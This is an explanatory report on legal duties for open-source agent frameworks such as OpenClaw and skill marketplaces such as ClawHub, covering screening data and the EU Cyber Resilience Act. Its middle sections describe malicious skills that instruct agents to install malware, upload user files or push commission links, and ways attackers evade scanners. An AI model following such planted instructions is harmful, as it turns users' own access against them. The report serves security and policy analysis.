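# Legal duties for open-source agent frameworks and agent skill marketplaces

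## Agent frameworks, skills and the people behind them

An agent framework is software that lets a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, plan a task, call tools and act on a user's files, accounts and devices. Several frameworks are open source, so anyone may use, change and share their code. Users extend an agent by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to learn a task. Third parties publish skills on skill marketplaces, where users or their agents find and install them. A free marketplace is usually called a registry.

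The law could hold several parties responsible when a skill causes harm. Maintainers publish an open-source project and control its releases and direction, while contributors supply code without that control. A skill's publisher wrote or at least uploaded it, and a marketplace operator hosts and distributes it. These parties range from hobbyists with a single text file to some of the largest AI companies, and the legal question is how far their duties should differ.

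### What a framework does

The best-known open-source framework is OpenClaw. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of the code-hosting site GitHub. Users install it on their own computer and message it through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. People have used it to clear inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*, its agents also run on a timer, so a user can ask them to manage an inbox for a week without prompting them again.

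An agent framework runs a simple loop. It sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request, such as "run this command" or "open this file". The framework carries out the request and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The model only produces text, which the framework, an ordinary program running under the user's account, turns into actions.

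### One skill, from folder to action

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the skill format that OpenClaw uses and released it as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Other companies have adopted it, and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the same kind of package. Someone who writes a skill for one product may therefore never learn which other agents load it.

OpenClaw's *Skill format* uses todoist-cli, a skill that manages a to-do list on the online service Todoist, as a worked example. The skill's folder needs only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that lists the skill's name, a one-line description, a version number and the skill's requirements. This skill requires curl, a common program for sending web requests, and an API key, a password-like string that lets software into the user's Todoist account. The instructions follow the header and are written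 in plain language. Authors can add scripts, reference documents or templates to the folder.

The Agent Skills standard divides what happens next into discovery, activation and execution. When a session starts, OpenClaw checks that curl is on the machine and that the key is available, and leaves the skill out if either is missing. It then writes the name, description and file location of each remaining skill into the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's message. By the formula in OpenClaw's *Skills*, todoist-cli would add 173 characters to the prompt, plus the length of its file path. The model receives nothing else from the skill at this stage.

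Suppose the user now types "remind me to call the dentist on Friday". The request fits the skill's description, so the model reads all of SKILL.md, which explains the web request that creates a task. The model writes a curl command with the dentist and the date filled in, and the framework runs it. OpenClaw has already put the user's API key where the programs it starts can find it, and removes the key when the run ends. Todoist's servers receive a request with a valid key, but nothing in it shows whether the idea came from the user, the model or the stranger who wrote the skill.

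A skill has no access of its own, so it acts with the user's. A phone app runs in its own compartment and has to ask before it opens the camera, whereas a skill is a set of instructions to a model that may already have access to the user's inbox, files and command line. OpenClaw uses the list of needs in the skill's header to decide whether the skill can run, but the list doesn't limit what the instructions can tell the model to do. A user can confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on the machine, and OpenClaw recommends one for untrusted inputs and risky tools.

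Skills can also include scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill with a Python script that extracts the fields of a form. Claude can run the script without first reading it, which saves compute, and the script works the same way every time. But this also lets code run on a user's machine when neither the user nor the model has looked at it. Todoist-cli needs no scripts, because an agent that can run commands needs only to read which ones to run. A skill without scripts can therefore still do harm.

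Downloaded skills can also override the ones that came with the framework. The ClawHub installer puts new skills in the user's workspace folder by default, and when two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the workspace copy instead of its own. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them, and Anthropic recommends a thorough audit of anything from a less trusted source. This leaves much of the checking to users, and attackers have already published malicious skills in bulk.

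### From one developer to a foundation

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, a developer in Austria. It launched in November 2025 and had two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's support.

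The OpenClaw Foundation had launched by the summer as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities and similar non-profits. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw named ten full-time staff, six in engineering and four in operations, supported by volunteer maintainers. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is also a major donor. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has assigned full-time maintainers to the project, and NVIDIA and Microsoft have built products on OpenClaw. Watt (2026) announced the software company Red Hat's sponsorship on 9 September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. The Foundation reports 4.5 million new "claws", its word for OpenClaw agents, every week, but does not explain how it counts them.

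It is not obvious who the maintainer is now. The Foundation pays the staff and describes its job as governance, funding and keeping the project independent. But "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", according to the same announcement, and Steinberger works for OpenAI, a large donor, where he leads a team that works on improvements to the product. The announcement also describes the Foundation as a steward, a term with a precise meaning in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

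### ClawHub and its operator

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry of skills and of plugins, which are larger extensions that can include skills. Each listing shows its owner, published versions, download counts and the result of a security scan, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can publish, subject to automated checks. Every skill carries the MIT-0 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, including commercially, without crediting the author. ClawHub does not support paid skills or revenue sharing.

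Under OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* rules, ClawHub's operator may hide or delete listings, block downloads of unsafe releases and ban publishers. It does not promise a warning first in obvious cases. OpenClaw's *Security* page directs anyone who finds a vulnerability in a third-party skill to the skill's publisher, and reserves ClawHub's own reporting channel for flaws in ClawHub itself.

It is hard to establish who that operator is in law, because none of the documents cited here names a company, a foundation or an individual as the legal person behind the registry. The usage rules refer to "ClawHub" and "we". OpenClaw's *Content Rights Requests* directs copyright complaints to "ClawHub staff" through a form on OpenClaw's web domain. The registry's code is in OpenClaw's GitHub account, and the Foundation's announcement describes ClawHub as part of the OpenClaw ecosystem. The terms that OpenClaw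 (2026) issued for its chat bots in August, after the Foundation's announcement, still name only "the OpenClaw project" as the operator.

The Foundation is the party most likely to be responsible for the project, but this is an inference from web addresses and shared code. A regulator must identify the person or body responsible for a project before it can send an order, and an injured user must do the same before suing.

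### The other marketplaces

AI companies also run their own marketplaces, with more control over what gets listed. OpenAI opened a curated directory of plugins for Codex, its coding agent, in March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex gets a plugin marketplace for Slack, Notion, Figma, and more* reported that self-publishing would come later. Outside developers can now submit plugins, with or without skills in them, for both Codex and ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, publishers must verify their identity as an individual or a business. Any skills in the plugin must complete a scan, and then a review team decides whether to approve the plugin. A plugin that connects to an outside service also needs five test cases in which it should act and three in which it should not. A plugin made only of skills needs no test cases, which is a little odd given how much an agent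 can do by following a skill's instructions.

Anthropic's directory lists skills, plugins and the connectors that link Claude to outside services. According to Anthropic's *Browse skills, connectors, and plugins in one directory*, a skill is on by default once a user adds it, and the user cannot edit the installed copy. Anthropic's policy forbids hidden or encoded instructions, as well as instructions that tell Claude to fetch more instructions from elsewhere. Community plugins get a basic automated review, and Anthropic gives a "Verified" badge to those that pass a further review.

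Anthropic's terms for the directory heavily favor the company. Publishers must indemnify Anthropic, meaning that they cover its losses if someone brings a claim over their software. Anthropic accepts no obligation to monitor submissions, but may test or remove them at any time. The indemnity determines whether Anthropic or the publisher pays for a claim, but it does not bind users who never signed it, and Anthropic can recover from a hobbyist only as much as the hobbyist owns.

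There are also independent directories. The operator of one, agentskill.sh, offers listings, ratings and installation instructions for skills that run on Claude, Cursor, Copilot and other agents, according to the site's *Terms of Service*.

### Duties before harm, liability after it

Two kinds of legal rule can apply to these people. The first is a duty to act before anything has gone wrong, for instance by fixing known flaws or keeping a channel open for complaints. A public authority enforces it and can usually impose a fine even if no user has lost anything. The second is liability, which allows a person who has suffered harm to sue whoever they hold responsible and seek compensation. In many cases they must prove carelessness, but under strict liability they need to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

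If a flaw in a skill like todoist-cli exposed its users' keys and the publisher ignored a report about it, a duty to fix known flaws would let an authority act before any thief used a key. A liability claim would have to wait until someone lost something, and would then be worth bringing only if the victim could find the defendant and the defendant could pay. However, duties that apply before any harm occurs burden every publisher they cover, including the great majority whose skills never hurt anyone.

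EU law comes in two main forms, regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly and in the same words in every member state. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries, are both regulations. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own legislation, so the details and start date can vary between countries. The EU's new rules on defective products are a directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write them into national law.

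### Five cases

We will test each of these laws on the same five cases. The first three concern people who publish skills, and the last two concern people who run marketplaces.

Case A is a hobbyist who publishes a free, text-only skill. ClawHub lists a similar real skill that contains no code and requires no keys. It is a guide to passing the registry's own security scanner.

In case B, a company gives away a skill that contains scripts and connects to the company's paid service. The plugin in ClawHub's *RADAAR* listing is a close match. It is free to install but needs an API key for RADAAR's social media service, and it gives an agent 94 tools for that service, including ones that schedule posts and send messages.

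Case C is an anonymous seller who charges for a skill. ClawHub doesn't allow paid skills, so the sale has to happen elsewhere. For example, the seller could use a publishing tool, described in Open Skill Index's *Skills ClawHub Publisher* entry, that links free ClawHub listings to products on Gumroad, a site for selling digital goods. It is unknown whether many people sell skills this way.

Case D is a non-profit with about ten staff that runs a free registry open to all publishers. The head count comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, and the registry is modelled on ClawHub. We assume that one legal person runs the whole operation, though the public documents leave this open.

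In Case E, a large AI company runs the marketplace, checks submissions before listing them, and makes the agent that loads the skills. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories are both examples.

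## How skills cause harm and what screening catches

A risky skill can be malicious, careless or over-privileged. The publisher of a malicious skill means to harm the people who install it, or to use their agents against others. A careless skill comes from an honest publisher but exposes a password or has a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An over-privileged skill also comes from an honest publisher and may have no flaw, but it has access to far more of the user's files and accounts than its task requires.

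The law has to treat careless and malicious publishers differently. A duty to fix known flaws suits careless publishers, who will probably want to fix a flaw once someone reports it. It does little about malicious publishers, who include the harmful part on purpose and may be impossible to find, so legal attention shifts to the marketplace. Over-privileged skills are hard for any legal rule to address because they work as described, and an injured user would have to argue that the skill's broad permissions were themselves a defect.

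### What risky skills look like

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that its publisher described as a calculator, but whose script also gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The harm can also lie in a skill's instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last instruction is to upload the user's file to an outside server for "validation".

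Careless skills can come from people with good reputations. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling a Roku television device, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill does what it claims, but it can also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, with no clear check on who sends them. Its description doesn't properly disclose this. Other careless publishers leave their own passwords in the files. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 12 working credentials in 238,180 skills. The first victim of a leak is usually the publisher, who pays when strangers use the account.

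Over-privileged skills are much harder to count because somebody has to decide how much access is too much. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured access without making that judgment. They scanned 6,309 listings on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, in July and August 2026, excluding the most popular skills and those nobody uses. Half the listings showed signs that the skill could run commands on the user's machine, and 13% that it could reach passwords or keys. Seven in ten had at least one powerful capability of this kind, while only one in twenty looked like a threat.

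In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found evidence of privileged access in 85% of the 64,324 ClawHub skills they could read. Their method searches a skill's text for patterns that suggest such access, and a web address can be enough to count as network access. The to-do skill todoist-cli would probably be counted as using commands, network access and credentials, although it only does what its user wants. Privileged access is normal for skills, so a rule against it would catch most of the registry.

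Users also cannot rely on what publishers declare. The skill format has an optional field that lists the tools a skill may use, but in at least one major agent this field only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of 6,061 listings declared anything, and that 59% of those 770 understated what the skill could do. Among the ClawHub listings that declared anything, 88% understated it.

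### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reported that 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. According to SC Media, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his own OpenClaw assistant.

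The skills looked like useful tools, but their instructions said that the user or agent first had to install other software, which was malware. On Macs, it was typically a program that steals passwords and other data, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. A separate group of skills stole the private keys to users' cryptocurrency. Some also scheduled the malware to run again later, so the attacker kept access after the user had removed the skill. Deleting such a listing from a marketplace protects future users but doesn't remove the malware from machines already infected.

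Attackers publish malicious skills in bulk. In *Technical Report*, written for the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) traced more than 40 skills to one party that was generating them with a program. In January, Liu and colleagues attributed 54% of the malicious skills they confirmed on two other registries to a single actor who imitated well-known brands. The number of malicious skills can therefore jump within days and is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

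### Why estimates run from 0.2% to 20%

Koi's count later rose to 824. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement by the technology company Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage seems to be based on an outdated registry size. Eight hundred is 20% of 4,000, about the size of ClawHub at the start of February. By 9 March it had 18,412 skills, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, and 800 would have been about 4% of those. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings on 22 June.

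Estimates also differ when the registry and the week are the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk examined 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, as of 3 February. They confirmed 76 as malicious, or 1.9%, compared with Koi's 12%. The 76 is a minimum, because they counted only skills that a person had checked and say they ran out of time to check every skill their tools flagged. They also report that 13.4% of skills had at least one "critical" issue, but this figure counts unconfirmed alerts from automated detectors, such as a download from an unfamiliar source. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, as many as 46.8% of ClawHub's skills would count as malicious if scanner reports were taken at face value, but those reports were also unconfirmed.

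The same confusion affects the best-known figure on vulnerable skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it analysed. The researchers collected skills from the registries skills.rest and skillsmp in December 2025 and analysed them with pattern-matching rules and a language model. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the tool's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. But "vulnerability" here covers malice, negligence and dangerous habits, and the researchers say their method cannot reliably tell these apart. A skill can count as vulnerable because it does not specify a fixed version of another program it uses. The researchers also put 5.2% of skills in a high-severity group whose patterns "strongly" suggest malicious intent, though they did not confirm that intent.

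Liu and colleagues, the team behind the calculator example, also tested how many skills misbehave. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries, and automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in a sealed environment with fake passwords for it to steal, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because the method misses malicious skills that passed the automated checks or behaved well during the short test.

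It could also be lower. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign, and found that the other 28 either had unclear intent or were risky without being malicious. The registries had removed all 157 after the original researchers reported them. Given the re-check, the removals may show only that the registries trusted the report, though the researchers took them as independent support for their findings. Some publishers may have lost harmless listings.

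The 0.52% reported by Holzbauer and colleagues is a share of flagged skills, not of all 238,180 skills they collected from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub. They examined the surrounding project for 2,887 skills that two separate scanners had both flagged, because an alarming command may make sense next to the rest of the code. Only 15 still looked suspicious. This sample leaves out ClawHub, where the known campaigns took place, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project. Two people checked the method by reviewing only 18 projects, all of which they judged benign.

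ClawHub's own automated review also produced a low figure, rating 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious on 31 May 2026. The figure comes from Koc and colleagues, two of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA. ClawHub had already deleted many skills from the earlier campaigns by that date. It also defines "malicious" more broadly than most. One of the 206 skills openly helps an agent get past the tests websites use to keep bots out, which may harm the websites but not the person who installs it.

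| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by Underhill | 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, nearly all on ClawHub, February 2026 | Confirmed malicious by hand | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, vulnerability study | 31,132 on two registries, December 2025 | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |
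| Liu and colleagues, behavioural study | 98,380 on two registries, January 2026 | Malicious when run, confirmed by hand | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | Automated "malicious" verdict | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on two marketplaces, July and August 2026 | Automated threat verdict | About 5% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged | Still suspicious in context | 0.52% |

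Most likely, well under 1% of listed skills are malicious in ordinary times, and a single campaign can push a small registry above 10%. The 5% figure is the main evidence against this, but its authors had not finished checking their threat verdicts by hand and give no estimate of how many were right.

All of these studies count listings, so they don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything. Download counts are a poor substitute. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub skills had 47% of all downloads, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate the numbers. The lack of data on installs and losses matters more for liability, which depends on someone's loss, than for duties that apply before any harm.

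### How far scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skill versions. VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of about seventy antivirus programs, flagged 7.8% of them. A static analyser, which searches for risky patterns without running anything, flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA that uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and access, flagged 48.7%. More than half the versions had at least one flag, but only 468 (0.69%) had flags from all three scanners. Of the flagged versions, 82% had a flag from only one scanner.

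The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal uses antivirus programs, which recognise known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for broad access and poor disclosure. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Among the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated "suspicious", meaning that users should review them first, SkillSpector flagged three quarters and VirusTotal an eighth. SkillSpector's criteria also lead it to flag many honest skills. It gave a risk score of 100 to one that connects an agent to the user's health data, whereas skills that ClawHub rated clean averaged 22. ClawHub rated this skill clean too, and both results are defensible.

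This comparison cannot establish which scanner is right. ClawHub's verdict comes from a language model that receives the three scanners' results as part of its evidence, so agreement with the verdict is partly circular. Xiong and Zhang therefore compared the scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills, drawn from a pool of 276 whose exact files were still available, without seeing the scanner results. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, while VirusTotal caught 25% and static analysis 22%. Even among the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The pool is small, and the reviewers flagged skills that concerned them, without requiring proof of malice.

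The same pattern appears outside ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills hosted on GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, and all five flagged the same 33.

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of accuracy, using 886 malicious skills and 591 benign ones. The best tool overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones, but no marketplace in the study uses it. SkillSpector caught between 69% and 94% of the malicious skills, depending on which language model it ran on, and wrongly flagged between 7% and 22% of the benign ones. ClawHub's own static rules flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

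Many errors occurred because a skill's purpose is hard to judge. One detector blocked a telephone skill for sending its key to the company that issued it, which is a normal part of logging in. In other cases, a detector found the harmful instruction but rated it as minor. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses by disguising harmful requests as ordinary setup, keeping the harmful part outside the published files, or preventing a scanner from reading everything. Researchers also wrote most of the malicious skills in the test, and detectors tended to do worse on real ones.

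### When malicious skills are rare

Even an accurate scanner can be wrong about most of the skills it flags. Suppose 200 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills are malicious, a rate of 0.2%, which is close to the lower estimates above. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would find 190 malicious skills, miss 10, and raise 4,990 false alarms. Fewer than 4% of the 5,180 skills it flags would be malicious.

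If the marketplace blocks every flagged skill, it blocks about 26 skills from honest publishers for each malicious one. If a person checks each flagged skill for ten minutes instead, the review takes 863 hours, or about five months for one full-time reviewer. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily staff this, but it would be a serious commitment for the non-profit in case D, which has about ten staff, and new skills would keep arriving during the review.

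A scanner's flags are much more reliable during a campaign. If 12% of the 100,000 skills were malicious, as in Koi's audit, the same scanner would catch 11,400 malicious skills and wrongly flag 4,400 safe ones, so 72% of its flags would be right. Strict blocking therefore makes much more sense during a campaign than when malicious skills are rare.

Test results can mislead when malicious skills are much rarer in a marketplace than in the test. In the trial by Yang and colleagues, 60% of the skills were malicious, and 96% of the best detector's flags were correct. In a marketplace with 200 malicious skills among 100,000, the same error rates would give 186 detections and about 6,290 false alarms, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. ClawHub's static rules would catch only about 15 of the 200. They would probably raise few false alarms, although finding none in a test of 591 benign skills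 is still compatible with up to about 500 among the marketplace's 99,800 benign skills.

Running the scanner is the cheap part of screening. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, their best detector could check all 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub for about $100, while the most expensive combination of detector and model would cost about $47,000. A second automated check could reduce the human work. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about one cent per case to examine the surrounding project, which cleared nearly all the skills that two scanners had flagged. However, this check needs a public project, and an attacker could build a convincing one.

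### ClawHub after February

ClawHub responded to the February campaigns by adding VirusTotal checks and ClawScan, its own automated review, and by blocking downloads of skills judged malicious. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, which added SkillSpector and a document explaining what each skill does. Koc and colleagues also mention a plan for digital signatures on skills, which ClawHub had not yet put in place. Yang and colleagues later found results from a Tencent scanner on the site as well.

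Unit 42 studied the marketplace between February and May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered a password stealer for Macs. They used the same fake installation step as the ClawHavoc skills, which had been public knowledge for more than three months. One of the two had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict.

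Another skill carried malware from the original campaign in a form that scanners often fail to read in full. The security company JFrog had disclosed it publicly in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub may not have seen JFrog's report. If it had, the two-month delay would count against ClawHub under any rule that makes a host responsible once it knows about a problem.

The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One offered advice on financial products, but it fetched its recommendations from the publisher's server and instructed the agent always to use links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change these recommendations after installation. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. A malware scanner would find little in either, because the harm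 comes from the agent's advice and the operator's incentives. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts.

More scanning has also brought more warnings. In Yang and colleagues' data, SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills, which is too many for the warning to help users choose. The written explanations are more useful. ClawHub's audit page for a connector to Anthropic's services calls it "mostly coherent", but warns that the connector sends requests through another company's account and includes an installer that nobody has verified. Reading this takes more effort than looking at a badge, but it allows a user to make a sensible decision.

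It has become harder for outside researchers to check whether screening has improved. ClawHub's public archive of skill files became inaccessible during the study by Xiong and Zhang, and the site stopped showing users' comments. ClawHub itself also had a security lapse. Holzbauer and colleagues found that its programming interface exposed publishers' email addresses, which the website does not show.

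### Protection elsewhere

Safeguards vary widely between marketplaces. Yang and colleagues list three outside scanners on skills.sh and none on skills.rest or on skillsmp, which indexes over four million skill files. Marketplaces that only link to skills face a further risk, because someone else could take over an abandoned project's name and replace its contents. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that linked to seven abandoned GitHub projects that could have been taken over this way. ClawHub largely avoids this problem because it distributes its own copies.

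Anthropic offers one of its scans only on Enterprise plans, according to its support page *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scan checks third-party skills and plugins when someone in the organisation uploads or edits them, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the skill unless someone with the right permission overrides it. The scan is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

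Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that the Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, while the cheaper Team plan accepts groups as small as two. To get the malware scan, a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft's marketplace for its VS Code editor, which scans every extension for free.

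Anthropic's public directory has separate checks that don't depend on the customer's plan, so Novaknown goes too far in claiming that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only on the Enterprise plan. Community plugins get a basic automated review, and the directory policy provides for continuing reviews after listing. The Enterprise restriction applies to skills that customers bring in themselves, for instance from ClawHub or a stranger's GitHub page, which are the ones Anthropic knows least about.

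The Enterprise plan's scan also has gaps. It skips anything an organisation installed before turning it on. It is unavailable to organisations that hold their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain none of their data, or use the settings for American health-privacy law, so some customers with especially sensitive data go without it. The scan checks only for skills built to misuse their access. Anthropic warns that passing it does not mean a skill is safe in every respect, and that it will not catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious. Skills that are carelessly written or have more access than they need can therefore pass, leaving customers to find the problems themselves.

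## Maintainers, manufacturers and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Cyber Resilience Act, moves much of the work of finding and fixing security flaws from customers to suppliers. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or a network, which clearly includes agent frameworks such as OpenClaw. A supplier's duties depend on its role. Companies that sell software have many, foundations that support free software have few, and hobbyists who give software away have none.

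On 27 July 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance on interpreting the Act, C(2026) 5252. It contains 67 examples, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Jones Day's briefing *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that national authorities are likely to look to it. The Commission had published a draft in March, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026). The final version kept the draft's main rules on free software, according to the law firm Orrick's summary *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

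### Is the software free and open source?

The Act imposes lighter duties on free and open-source software than on other software. To qualify, the software needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, change and redistribute it, and the publisher must share the source code openly. A company that shows its code only to paying customers doesn't share it openly, even if the licence grants all these rights.

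The Commission widened this definition slightly after the consultation, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), an industry group's review. Software can still qualify if its developers share code upstream, with the project it came from, or downstream, with people who build on it.

A free app gets no special treatment if it is closed-source. Its publisher is a manufacturer if it supplies the app in a business context, which authorities judge case by case from facts such as how regularly the publisher supplies the app and what the publisher intends. The gentler rules for open-source software apply to OpenClaw because its code is public and openly licensed.

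### Who controls it?

The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to free software that is not "under their responsibility". According to the Commission, software is under the responsibility of its maintainer, meaning whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Anyone else who supplies code is a contributor and has no duties under the Act for that software. Orrick confirms that the final guidance keeps this distinction.

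Tencent has assigned full-time "maintainers" to OpenClaw, but despite their title they are legally contributors unless they also control releases or the project's direction. The European Commission added in its draft that technical permissions, such as the right to change the code directly, are not enough. A company can therefore employ some of a project's busiest programmers without becoming responsible for the project.

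### Does the maintainer place it on the market?

Placing a product on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For downloadable software, this happens when the publisher first offers a finished version. In one of the draft's examples, one customer buys a version on 1 January 2028 and another buys the same version on 15 January, and both copies count as placed on the market on 1 January.

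A product keeps its original date after small updates, but counts as a new product after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The draft gives the example of a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and is later changed so that it can control them. An agent that could only read a user's email and was later given the ability to send it would probably also count as a new product, unless the original risk assessment had covered the change.

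Maintainers of free software place it on the market only if they monetise it. The simplest way to do so is to charge for the software or for some of its features. Many companies offer a paid edition alongside a free "community" edition with almost the same code. The Commission treats these as two products, and only the paid one is on the market.

A maintainer can also monetise free software indirectly, by using it to sell something else. One example in the draft is a free VPN app whose users can pay for extra servers. The skill in case B is free but connects to its publisher's paid service, so it would meet this test if a skill is a product at all. Requiring users to hand over personal data has the same effect, unless the maintainer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. For example, a free fitness app that requires users to accept targeted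 advertising is on the market.

Anyone can offer paid support, such as training, for a free tool without placing the tool on the market, as long as the support is optional and separate. A paid edition that comes with technical assistance is a product, but the draft lets individuals bundle support with access to the software if the price covers only their actual costs, including reasonable living expenses.

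Donations are harder to classify because the Act and the Commission's guidance differ slightly. Recital 15, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists donations that exceed the software's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but allows donations accepted "without the intention of making a profit". The Commission relies on this wording to conclude that a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if the money exceeds the costs. Orrick reports that this conclusion remains in the final guidance.

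However, a donation counts as a price if the donor gets something essential that others do not. Under the draft, a publisher who gives regular updates and guaranteed security fixes only to donors is a manufacturer. This rule is sensible, since users who can't get security fixes are the ones the Act most needs to protect.

Under recital 18, how software development was financed does not affect whether its supply is commercial. If a company pays a developer to add a feature and the developer shares the result freely, the payment does not place the software on the market. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the final guidance also generally leaves freely available software outside the Act unless someone markets it commercially.

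Non-profits can earn money from free software and still have its development exempted under Recital 18, provided they are set up so that all earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. In the draft's example, a non-profit earns money from search engines through its free browser, and the browser still does not count as being on the market. A company with the same browser and contracts would be a manufacturer.

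### Does an organisation give it lasting support?

Free software that nobody places on the market may still have an open-source software steward. The Act defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of specific free software over time and ensures its viability. Support can include hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development. The software must also be "intended for commercial activities". This is the case if, for example, companies build it into their paid products and regularly contribute code or money to maintain it.

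A steward must be a legal person, which is an organisation with rights and duties of its own, such as a company, an association or a foundation. An individual therefore cannot be a steward, as OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, thinks the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. are very probably stewards.

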